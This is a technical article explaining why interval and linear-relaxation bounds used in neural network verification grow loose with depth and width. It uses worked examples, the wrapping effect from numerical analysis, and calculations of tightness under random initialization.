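# Why over-approximation bounds grow loose in deep and wide neural networks

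## What a bound on a neural network is and how its looseness is measured

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some set. The sets of interest contain infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time cannot prove this. A proof needs a finite description of everything the network can output on the set, and an exact description takes too long to compute for all but small networks. Most verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, which is a larger and simpler set that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce and may contain others. Often this set is just a lower and an upper bound for each output. If it contains no unacceptable output, the network cannot produce one from the given inputs. However, over-approximations tend to grow from layer to layer, and in a deep or wide network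 the final one is often too large to prove anything.

### The verification question

A feed-forward network computes its output in a series of layers. The affine part of a layer multiplies the input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, which gives Wx + b. An activation function then acts on each number in the result separately. The usual choice in verification research is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number that enters an activation function belongs to one neuron. The width of a layer is its number of neurons, and the depth of a network is its number of layers. The last layer normally has no activation function. In a classifier, it produces one score, the logit, for each class, and the prediction is the class with the highest logit.

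If each pixel value of an image x can change by at most ε, the possible inputs form a box, a set with one interval per coordinate. The network's outputs on this box form the reachable set. The verification question is whether the correct label for x has the highest logit everywhere in the box. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* states this as an optimization problem in which, for each wrong class, the wrong logit minus the correct logit is maximized over the box. If all these maxima are below zero, the correct label has the highest logit at every point.

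Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small, seemingly robust network and an image of a handwritten eight. A gradient search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no way to change the prediction by shifting each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

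Exhaustive search is slow because of the ReLUs. Once we know which neurons have a positive input, the network is an affine function, and a linear program answers the question quickly. But k neurons allow up to 2^k such patterns, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof of this result and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. In practice, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) mention in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the early exact verifier Reluplex could take several hours on a single input to a network of 300 neurons.

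### Soundness and the answer "unknown"

A bound is sound if no input in the given set violates it. Suppose a verifier has a sound upper bound on the wrong logit minus the correct one. If the bound is −0.2, the true maximum is −0.2 or lower, which proves that the correct logit is always larger. If the bound is 0.6, the true maximum could be 0.6 or it could be −5, so the verifier has to return "unknown". *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a two-input network where the true maximum is −0.3 and the computed bound is 0.6, so the network is robust on the whole input set but the bound fails to prove it.

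A loose but sound bound can prevent a verifier from proving a true property, but it never produces a false proof. Verification researchers consider a false proof much worse than a missing one, and the scoring in their annual competition, VNN-COMP, reflects this. In the 2025 edition, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

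When the initial result is "unknown", some verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each case separately, a procedure known as branch and bound. With enough time they can decide every instance, so loose bounds make them slower instead of leaving instances undecided.

The word "sound" needs a qualification because verifiers usually treat networks as functions on real numbers, while computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, with a small rounding error after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) cites earlier work in which these errors were large enough to invalidate many of the verifiers' proofs. Bounds would still grow with depth and width if the arithmetic were exact.

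### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get sound bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a box after each layer from the box before it. For an affine layer it is convenient to describe the incoming box by its center c and its radius r, where r holds half the width of each interval. The outgoing box then has

- center Wc + b, and
- radius |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed.

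The absolute values come from the worst case. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum, which is largest when every input is at the end of its interval that increases the sum, so all the contributions add. ReLU is an increasing function, so IBP only has to apply it to the two endpoints, which turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Gowal and colleagues point out that the whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice. This efficiency is the main reason for using IBP.

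A network small enough to work through by hand shows what the rules do. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. After the ReLU these become h₁ and h₂. The output is m = h₁ + h₂ − 3.5, which stands for the wrong logit minus the correct one. (Gowal and colleagues recommend folding this subtraction into the last layer, because bounding two logits separately and then subtracting gives a looser result.)

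IBP puts both z₁ and z₂ in [−2, 2], both h₁ and h₂ in [0, 2], and m in [−3.5, 0.5]. The upper end is positive, so the answer is "unknown". The true range of m is narrower because h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum is again at most 2. So m lies in [−3.5, −1.5], and the correct label wins everywhere by at least 1.5.

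The excess arises because IBP puts a box around the values after every layer and keeps no record of how they arose. The final box is not the cause, since Mao and colleagues prove that the smallest correct box around the logit differences decides the verification question exactly. In the example, that box is [−3.5, −1.5].

### The ReLU triangle, and stable and unstable neurons

Other verifiers keep more information by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. They first need pre-activation bounds, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the value z that enters the neuron. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves z unchanged on the whole interval. If u ≤ 0, it returns zero on the whole interval. In both cases the neuron is already linear and a verifier can treat it exactly. The trouble comes when l < 0 < u, because the bend of the ReLU at zero then falls inside the interval. For that case Ehlers proposed,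 in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), three inequalities for the neuron's output h:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together the three enclose a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU on [l, u]. Salman and colleagues note that, for a single ReLU, no smaller convex set contains this graph.

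Many fast methods use a linear relaxation, which bounds the activation function with one line above and one below. They keep the upper line of the triangle and choose a single lower line. A verifier can then write a bound on the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer, substitute the lines for that layer, and repeat until the bound is a linear function of the network's inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to find. The methods differ in the lower line, which Fast-Lin and DeepZ make parallel to the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly drop this restriction and, according to Salman and colleagues, verify more as a result.

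In the example, both upper lines have the form h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the right-hand side is x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The bound on m is then −0.5. Linear relaxation proves the property that IBP could not, because x₂ cancels in the sum. The bound is still 1 above the true maximum of m.

A ReLU neuron is stable if its input keeps one sign on the whole input set and unstable if the sign changes. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) uses this definition. A verifier usually cannot observe stability directly, so it relies on computed bounds. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), for example, classify neurons by the signs of the lower and upper bounds, l and u, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a neuron's input ranges over [0.1,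 0.9] but the computed bounds are [−0.2, 1.2]. The neuron is stable, but the verifier has to treat it as unstable and use a triangle relaxation, although a straight line would have been exact. Loose bounds in early layers can therefore cause extra approximation in later ones, even at neurons that needed none.

### Where the excess comes from

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of looseness. Geometric loss arises when the shape a verifier uses to store a set cannot exactly represent the image of an affine layer. Functional loss arises when the verifier replaces the activation function with a simpler approximation that is looser than necessary on the stored set.

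The first layer of the example has a lot of geometric loss. It turns the square of inputs into a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The diamond has area 8, and the smallest box around it has area 16. The box includes the point (2, 2), where each coordinate is possible separately but the combination would require x₁ = 2, which is outside the input square. The mismatch can be much worse in higher dimensions. Chiu and colleagues give the example of a ball in n dimensions, where the corners of the enclosing box are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a 32-by-32-pixel color image, the factor is about 55.

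The two losses are harder to separate than their names suggest, because a poor shape can force a poor replacement for the ReLU. On the diamond, the flat bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is correct and would give the exact maximum of m. A verifier that stores the box can't use this bound, since its lines must also hold at (2, 2), where the sum is 4. Chiu and colleagues find no functional loss in α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN that tunes the slopes of its lower lines, because those lines do as well as the ReLU itself on the box. By their accounting, all of its looseness is geometric, even the part that seems to come from replacing the ReLU with straight lines.

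### Three measures that can disagree

The most direct measure of looseness is box width, Δ, the upper bound minus the lower bound for a neuron. Shi and colleagues, who call it "tightness" (a word used differently below), use it to track how IBP boxes grow from layer to layer. Box width is easy to compute, but it combines the bounds' excess width with the network's real variation. A neuron whose value ranges over a wide interval has a large Δ even when its bounds are exact.

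Mao and colleagues introduced a relative measure, tightness (τ), which for each output is the width of the smallest correct box divided by the width of the IBP box. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that almost all of the IBP box's width is excess.

The measure of most practical interest is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct label under every allowed perturbation. It depends on the bounds and on how far the correct logit exceeds the others.

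Two small changes to the last layer of the example are enough to pull the three apart.

| Last layer | True range of m | IBP range of m | Δ | τ | IBP verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ − 3.5 | [−3.5, −1.5] | [−3.5, 0.5] | 4 | 0.5 | unknown |
| weights and bias halved | [−1.75, −0.75] | [−1.75, 0.25] | 2 | 0.5 | unknown |
| h₁ + h₂ − 4.5 | [−4.5, −2.5] | [−4.5, −0.5] | 4 | 0.5 | proved |

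Halving the last layer halves Δ but makes the property no easier to prove. The true range shrinks by the same factor, so τ stays at 0.5, and the sign of the upper bound, on which the proof depends, doesn't change. Lowering the bias by 1 changes neither Δ nor τ, but the property becomes provable because the correct label has a larger lead.

τ is hard to compute for a ReLU network of realistic size, because finding the smallest correct box is as hard as exact verification. Mao and colleagues therefore use a local version, which compares how fast the two boxes grow with ε in the limit of a very small input box, where no neuron changes sign and the network is affine. They checked this against exact values on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. The average relative error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. Larger input boxes make more neurons unstable,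 and the accuracy of the local version for those boxes is unknown.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a linear relaxation if time ran out, and counted the image as a failure if the relaxation could not verify it either. For one network they compared, the solver timed out on 58 of 10,000 test images at the largest of three perturbation sizes, which could have lowered the network's certified accuracy by up to 0.58 percentage points.

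Measurements on trained networks also show that a higher τ does not always come with higher certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images. At ε = 2/255, a network trained on IBP bounds had a τ of 0.803 and a certified accuracy of 51.3%. A network trained with IBP-R, which uses interval bounds only as a weak penalty, had a τ of 0.033 and a certified accuracy of 62.0%, a figure they took from earlier work. At ε = 8/255, the IBP network had the higher certified accuracy, at 31.0% compared with 27.9% for IBP-R. The IBP network had the higher τ at both sizes. Mao and colleagues certified their own networks with a branch-and-bound verifier, whose bounds are tighter than those of IBP. A low τ shows that IBP works poorly on a given network, but a stronger verifier may still find a proof.

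## How interval bounds discard the relations between neurons

Interval bounds can be loose even when every ReLU is stable, and therefore linear over the input range. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) give a minimal example in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Their network has one input z in [0, 1] and two hidden neurons, which compute z + 2 and −z + 2. Both values are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Their sum, the output, is always 4. IBP puts the first neuron in [2, 3] and the second in [1, 2], and adding the endpoints gives [3, 5]. To reach 5, z would have to be 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second.

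Each hidden neuron's interval is exact. The excess appears in the last step, because the two intervals don't capture the fact that one neuron rises by as much as the other falls. Xiao and colleagues fix this by replacing a hidden neuron's output with a formula in the previous layer's values, once the bounds show that the neuron is always active. Here the two formulas add up to 4 because z cancels.

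The substitution works only for stable neurons and takes more memory and training time than plain intervals. But in the third layer of networks that recognize handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval bounds overestimated the number of unstable neurons by as much as 128.5%. With the substitution, the overestimate was below 36.8%.

### A rotation repeated eight times

In a deeper network, the excess from one layer becomes part of the input to the next. A network with two neurons per layer and no activation functions shows this. Each layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, which sends (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). Eight layers make a full turn, so the network returns its input unchanged.

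Let both inputs range over [−1, 1], a box of radius 1. The first layer turns this square into a diamond whose corners are √2 from the center. IBP computes the smallest box around the diamond, which has radius √2. The second layer turns the diamond back into a square of radius 1, but IBP has kept only the box. It rotates the whole box, including corners that the network cannot reach, and the radius grows by a factor of √2 again, to 2.

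| Layers | Smallest correct radius | IBP radius | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 |

After eight layers the box is 16 times too wide in each direction, and its area is 256 times too large.

The excess depends on how the full turn is divided into layers, even though all the resulting networks compute the same function and so have the same true output range. For a rotation by an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, each layer multiplies the width of the box by cos α + sin α, as Neumaier (2002) calculates in *Taylor forms*, a review of methods for computing guaranteed bounds. Four layers of 90 degrees produce no excess, because each one maps the square onto itself. Sixteen layers of 22.5 degrees produce a box about 72 times too wide. As the number of layers increases and each rotation gets smaller,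 the total factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

### Positive and negative paths

Mao and colleagues prove a general formula for linear networks, which have weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and no activation functions. Let ε be the vector of input radii. Biases move the center of a box without changing its size, so the formula can ignore them. The two radii at the output are

- smallest correct box: |W_L…W₁|ε
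- IBP box: |W_L|…|W₁|ε

where the bars again remove the minus signs from every entry of a matrix.

The proof starts with a single layer with matrix W, for which the IBP rule gives the radius |W|ε. Each output can reach this distance from its center, so the IBP box is the smallest correct box for one layer. A linear network with L layers computes the same function as one layer with the matrix W_L…W₁, which gives the first formula. IBP applies the single-layer rule L times, which gives the second. Mao and colleagues also wrote all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

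The formulas differ only in whether they take absolute values before or after multiplying the weight matrices. Each entry of W_L…W₁ is a sum over all paths from one input to one output, where a path passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and contributes the product of the weights along it. Positive and negative contributions cancel in this sum, but they can't cancel in IBP because it makes every contribution positive before adding them.

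In the rotation network, 128 paths connect each input to each output, because each of the seven hidden layers has two neurons. Every path contributes 1/16 or −1/16. Between the first input and the first output, 72 paths are positive and 56 are negative, so their sum is 16/16 = 1. Between the second input and the first output, there are 64 of each, so they cancel. The correct radius of the first output is therefore 1 + 0 = 1. IBP adds the absolute values of the contributions, which gives 128/16 = 8 for each input and a radius of 16.

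A verifier could avoid the problem in a purely linear network by multiplying the matrices first. ReLUs between the layers usually prevent this, because no single matrix describes an unstable neuron. The path formula still applies to the very small input boxes used to define local tightness. Mao and colleagues compute it by deleting all paths through inactive neurons and comparing the remaining paths with and without their signs.

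### When interval bounds lose nothing

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if the IBP box equals the smallest correct box for every input box. They give a condition for two-layer linear networks. If A is the first weight matrix and B is the second, the path from input j through hidden neuron k to output i contributes B_ik·A_kj. The network is propagation invariant if and only if, for each input-output pair, these contributions are all at least zero or all at most zero. This follows from the path formula, since the absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values only when no two terms have opposite signs.

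Non-negative weights meet the condition because they make every path non-negative. They remain sufficient when ReLUs are present, because no neuron's value can fall when an input rises. All neurons therefore reach their upper bounds together when every input is at its upper end, and their lower bounds together when every input is at its lower end. But a network whose outputs can never fall when an input rises is very restricted, and Mao and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-negative weights significantly reduced performance.

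The condition allows some negative weights. Take two inputs in [−1, 1], hidden neurons h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = −x₁ − x₂, and the output h₁ − h₂, without activation functions. The output equals 2x₁ + 2x₂. Each path through h₂ has two negative weights, so the product of the weights is positive along every path in the network, and IBP finds the exact range [−4, 4]. If the output is h₁ + h₂ instead, it is always zero, but IBP still returns [−4, 4].

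The condition is nevertheless strict for dense layers, in which no weight is zero. In a propagation-invariant network, four paths connect any two inputs to any two outputs through a given hidden neuron k. Each path contributes the product of its two weights, and each of the four weights appears in exactly two paths, so the product of the four contributions is a positive square. All paths between the same input and output agree in sign, so each contribution has the sign of the corresponding entry of BA. The product of these four entries is therefore also positive, and any three of their signs determine the fourth.

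If BA is a d × d matrix with no zero entries, applying this rule repeatedly determines every sign from the signs in one row and one column. So only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 199 out of 10,000 when d = 100.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can be exact for every output of a dense two-layer network only if each pair of outputs responds in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. A network that computes both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ violates this condition because its outputs respond in the same direction to x₁ but in opposite directions to x₂, so IBP must lose precision on at least one of them.

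Zeros in the weight matrices relax the rule. If A is the identity matrix, only one path connects each input to each output, so nothing can cancel and B may have any signs. In dense networks, adding layers makes the rule stricter. With L layers of width d, there are d^(L−1) paths between each input and output, or 10,000 for three layers of width 100, and all of them must agree in sign. Networks rarely satisfy this rule by chance, although training on interval bounds can bring them close to it.

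### Exponential growth in random orthogonal layers

*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows how much precision IBP loses in one class of linear networks whose signs follow no pattern. Their layers are random orthogonal matrices, which generalize rotations and reflections to n dimensions. These matrices preserve the length of every vector, so the network itself never stretches its inputs. Krukowski and colleagues chose them because they consider them a natural way to initialize a deep network.

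Each row of a random orthogonal matrix is a random vector of length 1. If the incoming box has the same radius in every coordinate, IBP multiplies that radius by the sum of the absolute values in the row. For any vector of length 1, this sum lies between 1 and √n. For a random one it is close to √(2n/π), about 80% of the maximum. The spread around this value stays bounded as n grows, so in a wide layer most neurons get nearly the same radius. The box entering the next layer is again almost a cube, and the same factor applies once more. After k layers the IBP radius is approximately

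(√(2n/π))^k

times the input radius. The smallest correct box does not grow in this way. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so the correct radius stays near √(2n/π) times the input radius at any depth.

For n = 100, the factor √(2n/π) is about 7.98. With an input radius of 1, the results are:

| Layers | Correct radius | IBP radius | IBP radius ÷ correct radius |
|---|---|---|---|
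| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 32,000 | 4,100 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.0 billion | 130 million |

Depth appears in the exponent and width in the base. Quadrupling the width to 400 doubles the factor per layer, which makes the excess over ten layers 2⁹, or 512, times larger.

These figures are approximations for wide layers, and they depend on the matrices being random. IBP is exact for some orthogonal matrices, such as the identity and any matrix that only reorders its inputs. The result also does not cover ReLUs or trained weights. It does isolate the effect of discarding the relations between neurons, because the network is linear and its true box does not grow after the first layer, yet the IBP box still grows exponentially. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth for the more common Gaussian initialization, at a rate derived in the next section.

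### The wrapping effect in numerical analysis

Numerical analysts knew this problem long before anyone verified neural networks. They call it the wrapping effect, because each step of a computation wraps a set in a box that doesn't fit it. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016), in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, credit Ramon Moore with first observing it in 1965. Moore was developing interval methods for differential equations. An ordinary solver starts from one initial state and computes an approximate solution in small time steps. A verified solver starts from a box of possible initial states and computes a set that is certain to contain all the solutions. Each time step corresponds to a layer of a neural network.

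*On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) describes Moore's classical example, the pair of equations u₁′ = u₂ and u₂′ = −u₁. Its solutions circle the origin, so each time step is a rotation by a small angle. A verified solver that stores a box after each step picks up solutions that did not start in the original box, and it must enclose those in every later step too. Since the rotations are the same as in the network above, one revolution in many small steps makes the box about 535 times too wide. Smaller steps make the wrapping worse here, although they usually make a numerical method more accurate.

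Interval bounds can grow loose even when a computation starts from a single point, because rounding errors turn the point into a box of small but positive width. Rump (1999), in *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, repeats the 45-degree rotation from such a point. Over 100 steps, the width grows by a factor of exactly (√2)^100 = 2^50, or about 10^15 (Rump gives more than 10^16), which is enough to turn an error in the sixteenth digit into one in the first or second.

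Rump also carried out Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, with intervals in place of numbers. For random matrices with 10 rows, the last entry computed had an uncertainty of about 10^−13. With 50 rows the uncertainty was 0.03, and with 60 rows the method broke down. Rump attributes the failure to the number of operations; the matrices were not unusually sensitive to errors.

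Neumaier distinguishes two sources of overestimation, wrapping and cancellation. Wrapping comes from long chains of nested operations. Cancellation occurs when a sum or difference is much smaller than its terms but their interval widths still add up. The example with the constant output 4 shows cancellation between z and −z, and the repeated rotation shows wrapping. Neumaier treats both as forms of dependence, a general term for overestimation that arises when a variable enters a calculation more than once. Neher and colleagues instead attribute wrapping to the shape of the enclosing set and treat it as separate from dependence. In a linear network, the path formula covers all of these cases.

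### Remedies from interval arithmetic

Some remedies replace the upright box with a tilted one. The solver stores a box and a matrix, and the enclosing set is the image of the box under the matrix. In the parallelepiped method, the matrix is the product of all the steps so far. This works well for a pure rotation because the stored shape turns with the solutions. Nedialkov and colleagues explain that for most other systems, the matrix soon becomes almost singular and flattens the box into a thin sliver. The solver must express each new error in these distorted coordinates, and the bounds become very wide.

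Rudolf Lohner's QR method avoids this by splitting the matrix into a rotation and a remainder at every step and keeping only the rotation as the new coordinate system. The enclosing shape is then a rotated box, which cannot collapse. It fits the accumulated set less closely than the parallelepiped, but it handles rotation, contraction and shear at the same time. Nedialkov and colleagues call it the most successful general scheme up to that point, but mention an example by Wolfgang Kühn in which it fails badly.

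Taylor models describe the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the remaining error. The polynomial preserves the relations between variables and can represent curved sets. Neumaier reports one comparison, on a simple planetary motion problem, in which a Taylor-model program was four orders of magnitude more accurate than Lohner's program but over 1,000 times slower.

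Neumaier objects, however, to the claim that Taylor models practically eliminate wrapping, because the error interval is still a box. In an example with two variables, the distance between nearby solutions eventually doubles with each step, while the error interval grows tenfold. The matrix for one step is

A = (6.2, −3.8; 6.3, −3.7)

with the semicolon separating its rows. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so repeated steps stretch a typical vector by a factor that approaches 2. Without the minus signs, both rows add up to 10, and this is the factor that applies to the error interval. Neumaier concludes that Taylor models need additional techniques against wrapping, and considers Kühn's the most promising. Kühn encloses the solutions in zonotopes, which are the shapes that result from applying an affine map to a box, usually one with more dimensions than the shape itself.

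Affine arithmetic also produces zonotopes. It writes each quantity as a center plus multiples of shared symbols, each standing for an unknown number in [−1, 1]. In the network of Xiao and colleagues, the input is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is one of these symbols. The hidden neurons become 2.5 + 0.5e and 1.5 − 0.5e, and their sum is exactly 4. Affine maps cause no loss in this representation because the shared symbols record which quantities vary together.

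Rump and Kashiwagi show in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* that basic affine arithmetic can be worse than interval arithmetic for nonlinear operations. For a quantity between 1 and 3, its standard multiplication rule puts the square in [−1, 9], while interval arithmetic gives [1, 9]. They compute an ordinary interval alongside the affine form and use both, so the result is never worse than the interval alone.

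Krukowski and colleagues adapted affine arithmetic to neural networks, along with doubletons, a representation from Lohner's line of work that stores the image of the input box separately from the accumulated errors. Both are exact on linear layers, so they avoid the exponential growth that IBP shows with orthogonal matrices. The methods had to be changed from their use in differential equations, where a small time step barely alters the state and keeps the number of variables fixed, because a network layer can transform its input completely and change its dimension. ReLU is also not smooth, unlike the equations in the original applications.

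Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic over doubletons because it gives bounds of similar size and is orders of magnitude faster on large networks. At each unstable ReLU, affine arithmetic substitutes an affine function and adds a new symbol for the error. The number of symbols, and therefore the computing time, depends on the input box as well as the size of the network.

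## How width and depth set the growth rate in untrained networks

Before training, a neural network's weights are random, so we can average the path formula over them and calculate how fast IBP boxes should grow, given only the number of layers and their widths. Smaller initial weights can stop the box width Δ from growing, but they don't affect the tightness τ.

### The difference gain

Most of the common initialization rules draw each starting weight independently from a distribution symmetric about zero. The distribution's spread depends on the layer's fan-in n, the number of inputs to each of its neurons. Shi and colleagues calculated how much IBP boxes widen under such rules by comparing the expected width of the pre-activation bounds in consecutive layers.

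Suppose the intervals entering a layer have expected width δ. For each neuron, IBP multiplies each incoming width by the absolute value of its weight and adds the n products. The weights are independent of earlier layers, so the expected width of the neuron's interval is n·E|W|·δ, where E|W| is the average absolute value of a weight.

The incoming intervals have already gone through a ReLU, which halves their expected width. For example, the ReLU turns the interval [−1, 3] into [0, 3], which has width 3. Because the weight distribution is symmetric about zero, the mirror image [−3, 1] is equally likely, and the ReLU turns it into [0, 1], which has width 1. Both intervals had width 4, and their average width is now 2. The average width also halves for stable neurons, since [1, 3] keeps its width of 2 and [−3, −1] shrinks to a point, which gives an average of 1.

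Together, these steps give the difference gain, the expected factor by which box width grows from one layer to the next:

difference gain = (n/2)·E|W|

Shi and colleagues mainly study PyTorch's default initialization, which they call Xavier initialization. It draws weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the fan-in. Their average absolute value is 1/(2√n), so the gain is √n/4. The gain exceeds 1 for any fan-in above 16 and reaches 45.25 for a layer with 32,768 inputs.

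Other standard initializations have even larger gains. Shi and colleagues measured these averages over 100 random trials:

| Initialization | Approximate gain | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 0.25√n | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier, Gaussian | 0.40√n | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Kaiming, uniform | 0.61√n | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
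| Kaiming, Gaussian | 0.56√n | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Orthogonal | 0.40√n | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |

They give no formula for orthogonal weights, but the one in the table follows from the growth factor √(2n/π) that Krukowski and colleagues found for random orthogonal layers. Halving this factor to account for the ReLU gives about 0.40√n, which agrees with the measurements.

Kaiming initialization keeps the typical size of the neurons' values constant from layer to layer, but its gains are among the largest. A sum of n random terms with mixed signs grows like √n, so weights proportional to 1/√n keep the values stable. IBP adds absolute values, and their sum grows like n, so the weights would have to be proportional to 1/n to keep the boxes stable.

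### Seven layers in a row

In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small patch of the image. For a k × k patch with c channels, the fan-in is k²c, whatever the size of the image. A neuron in a fully connected layer receives the whole input, so its fan-in can be far larger.

CNN-7, a seven-layer network often used in certified training, has both kinds. Its five convolutional layers have 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 channels. A fully connected layer of 512 neurons and a classification layer follow. For color images of 32 by 32 pixels, the PyTorch default gives the following growth:

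| Layer | Fan-in | Growth factor | Box width relative to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 2.60 | 2.6 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.00 | 16 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.00 | 94 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.49 | 790 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.49 | 6,700 |
| Fully connected | 32,768 | 45.25 | 300,000 |
| Classification | 512 | 5.66 | 1.7 million |

The first factor is √27/2 instead of √27/4 because no ReLU comes before the first layer. The factors multiply because weights in different layers are independent. The calculation ignores the edges of the image, where some neurons have fewer inputs.

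If each pixel can change by at most 2/255, the input intervals are about 0.016 wide and the expected width of the logit intervals is about 27,000. Bounds this wide cannot prove anything about a classifier whose logits are typically of order 1 or smaller. Shi and colleagues also plotted the average box width in each layer of a simple untrained convolutional network and found that the bounds explode in practice.

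### Tightness of two random layers

The difference gain describes only absolute width. To find how much of that width is excess, Mao and colleagues calculated τ for random weights. They define τ at initialization as the expected radius of the smallest correct box divided by the expected radius of the IBP box. This ratio is much easier to calculate than the average τ of many random networks, though the two are not quite the same.

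A two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons has d paths between any input and any output. If the weights are Gaussian with mean zero, each path contributes the product of two independent Gaussian numbers, X and Y. We can set their standard deviation to 1 because rescaling a layer changes both boxes by the same factor.

IBP adds the absolute values of these products. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is √(2/π), so each path, as a product of two such variables, contributes 2/π on average, and the d paths together contribute an average of 2d/π.

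The correct radius depends on the absolute value of the signed sum X₁Y₁ + … + X_dY_d. For fixed values of Y, this sum is Gaussian, and its standard deviation is the length of the vector (Y₁, …, Y_d). Its expected absolute value is therefore √(2/π) times that length. The average length of a Gaussian vector in d dimensions is √2·Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Dividing the correct radius by the IBP radius gives

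τ(d) = √π·Γ((d+1)/2) / (d·Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d))

With one hidden neuron, τ is 1 because there is only one path and nothing can cancel. It falls to 0.785 with two neurons, 0.125 with 100, and 0.056 with 500, where the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. Quadrupling the number of hidden neurons roughly halves τ.

### Adding layers

For a linear network with L layers, Mao and colleagues prove that

τ ≤ τ(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋

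where d_min is the width of the narrowest hidden layer and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. The proof groups the layers into consecutive pairs. Each pair loses the two-layer factor for the width between its layers, and the factors multiply because the pairs are independent. Seven layers of width 500 make three pairs with one layer left over, so τ is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018. The IBP box is at least 5,700 times too wide.

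The true excess is much larger, because the proof counts the cancellation within each pair but not the cancellation between pairs. With Gaussian weights, an exact calculation is also possible. Follow the effect of one input through the network. The first layer turns it into a Gaussian vector. Each later layer multiplies this vector by a new Gaussian matrix, which produces another Gaussian vector and multiplies the length by an independent random factor. The expected lengths therefore multiply, and

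τ = τ(d₁)·τ(d₂)·…·τ(d_{L−1})

with one factor for each hidden layer. Seven layers of width 500 have six hidden layers between them, which gives a τ of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. The IBP box is 32 million times too wide.

| Layers of width 500 | Upper bound on τ from pairs | Exact τ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.0031 |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 0.00018 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 14 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

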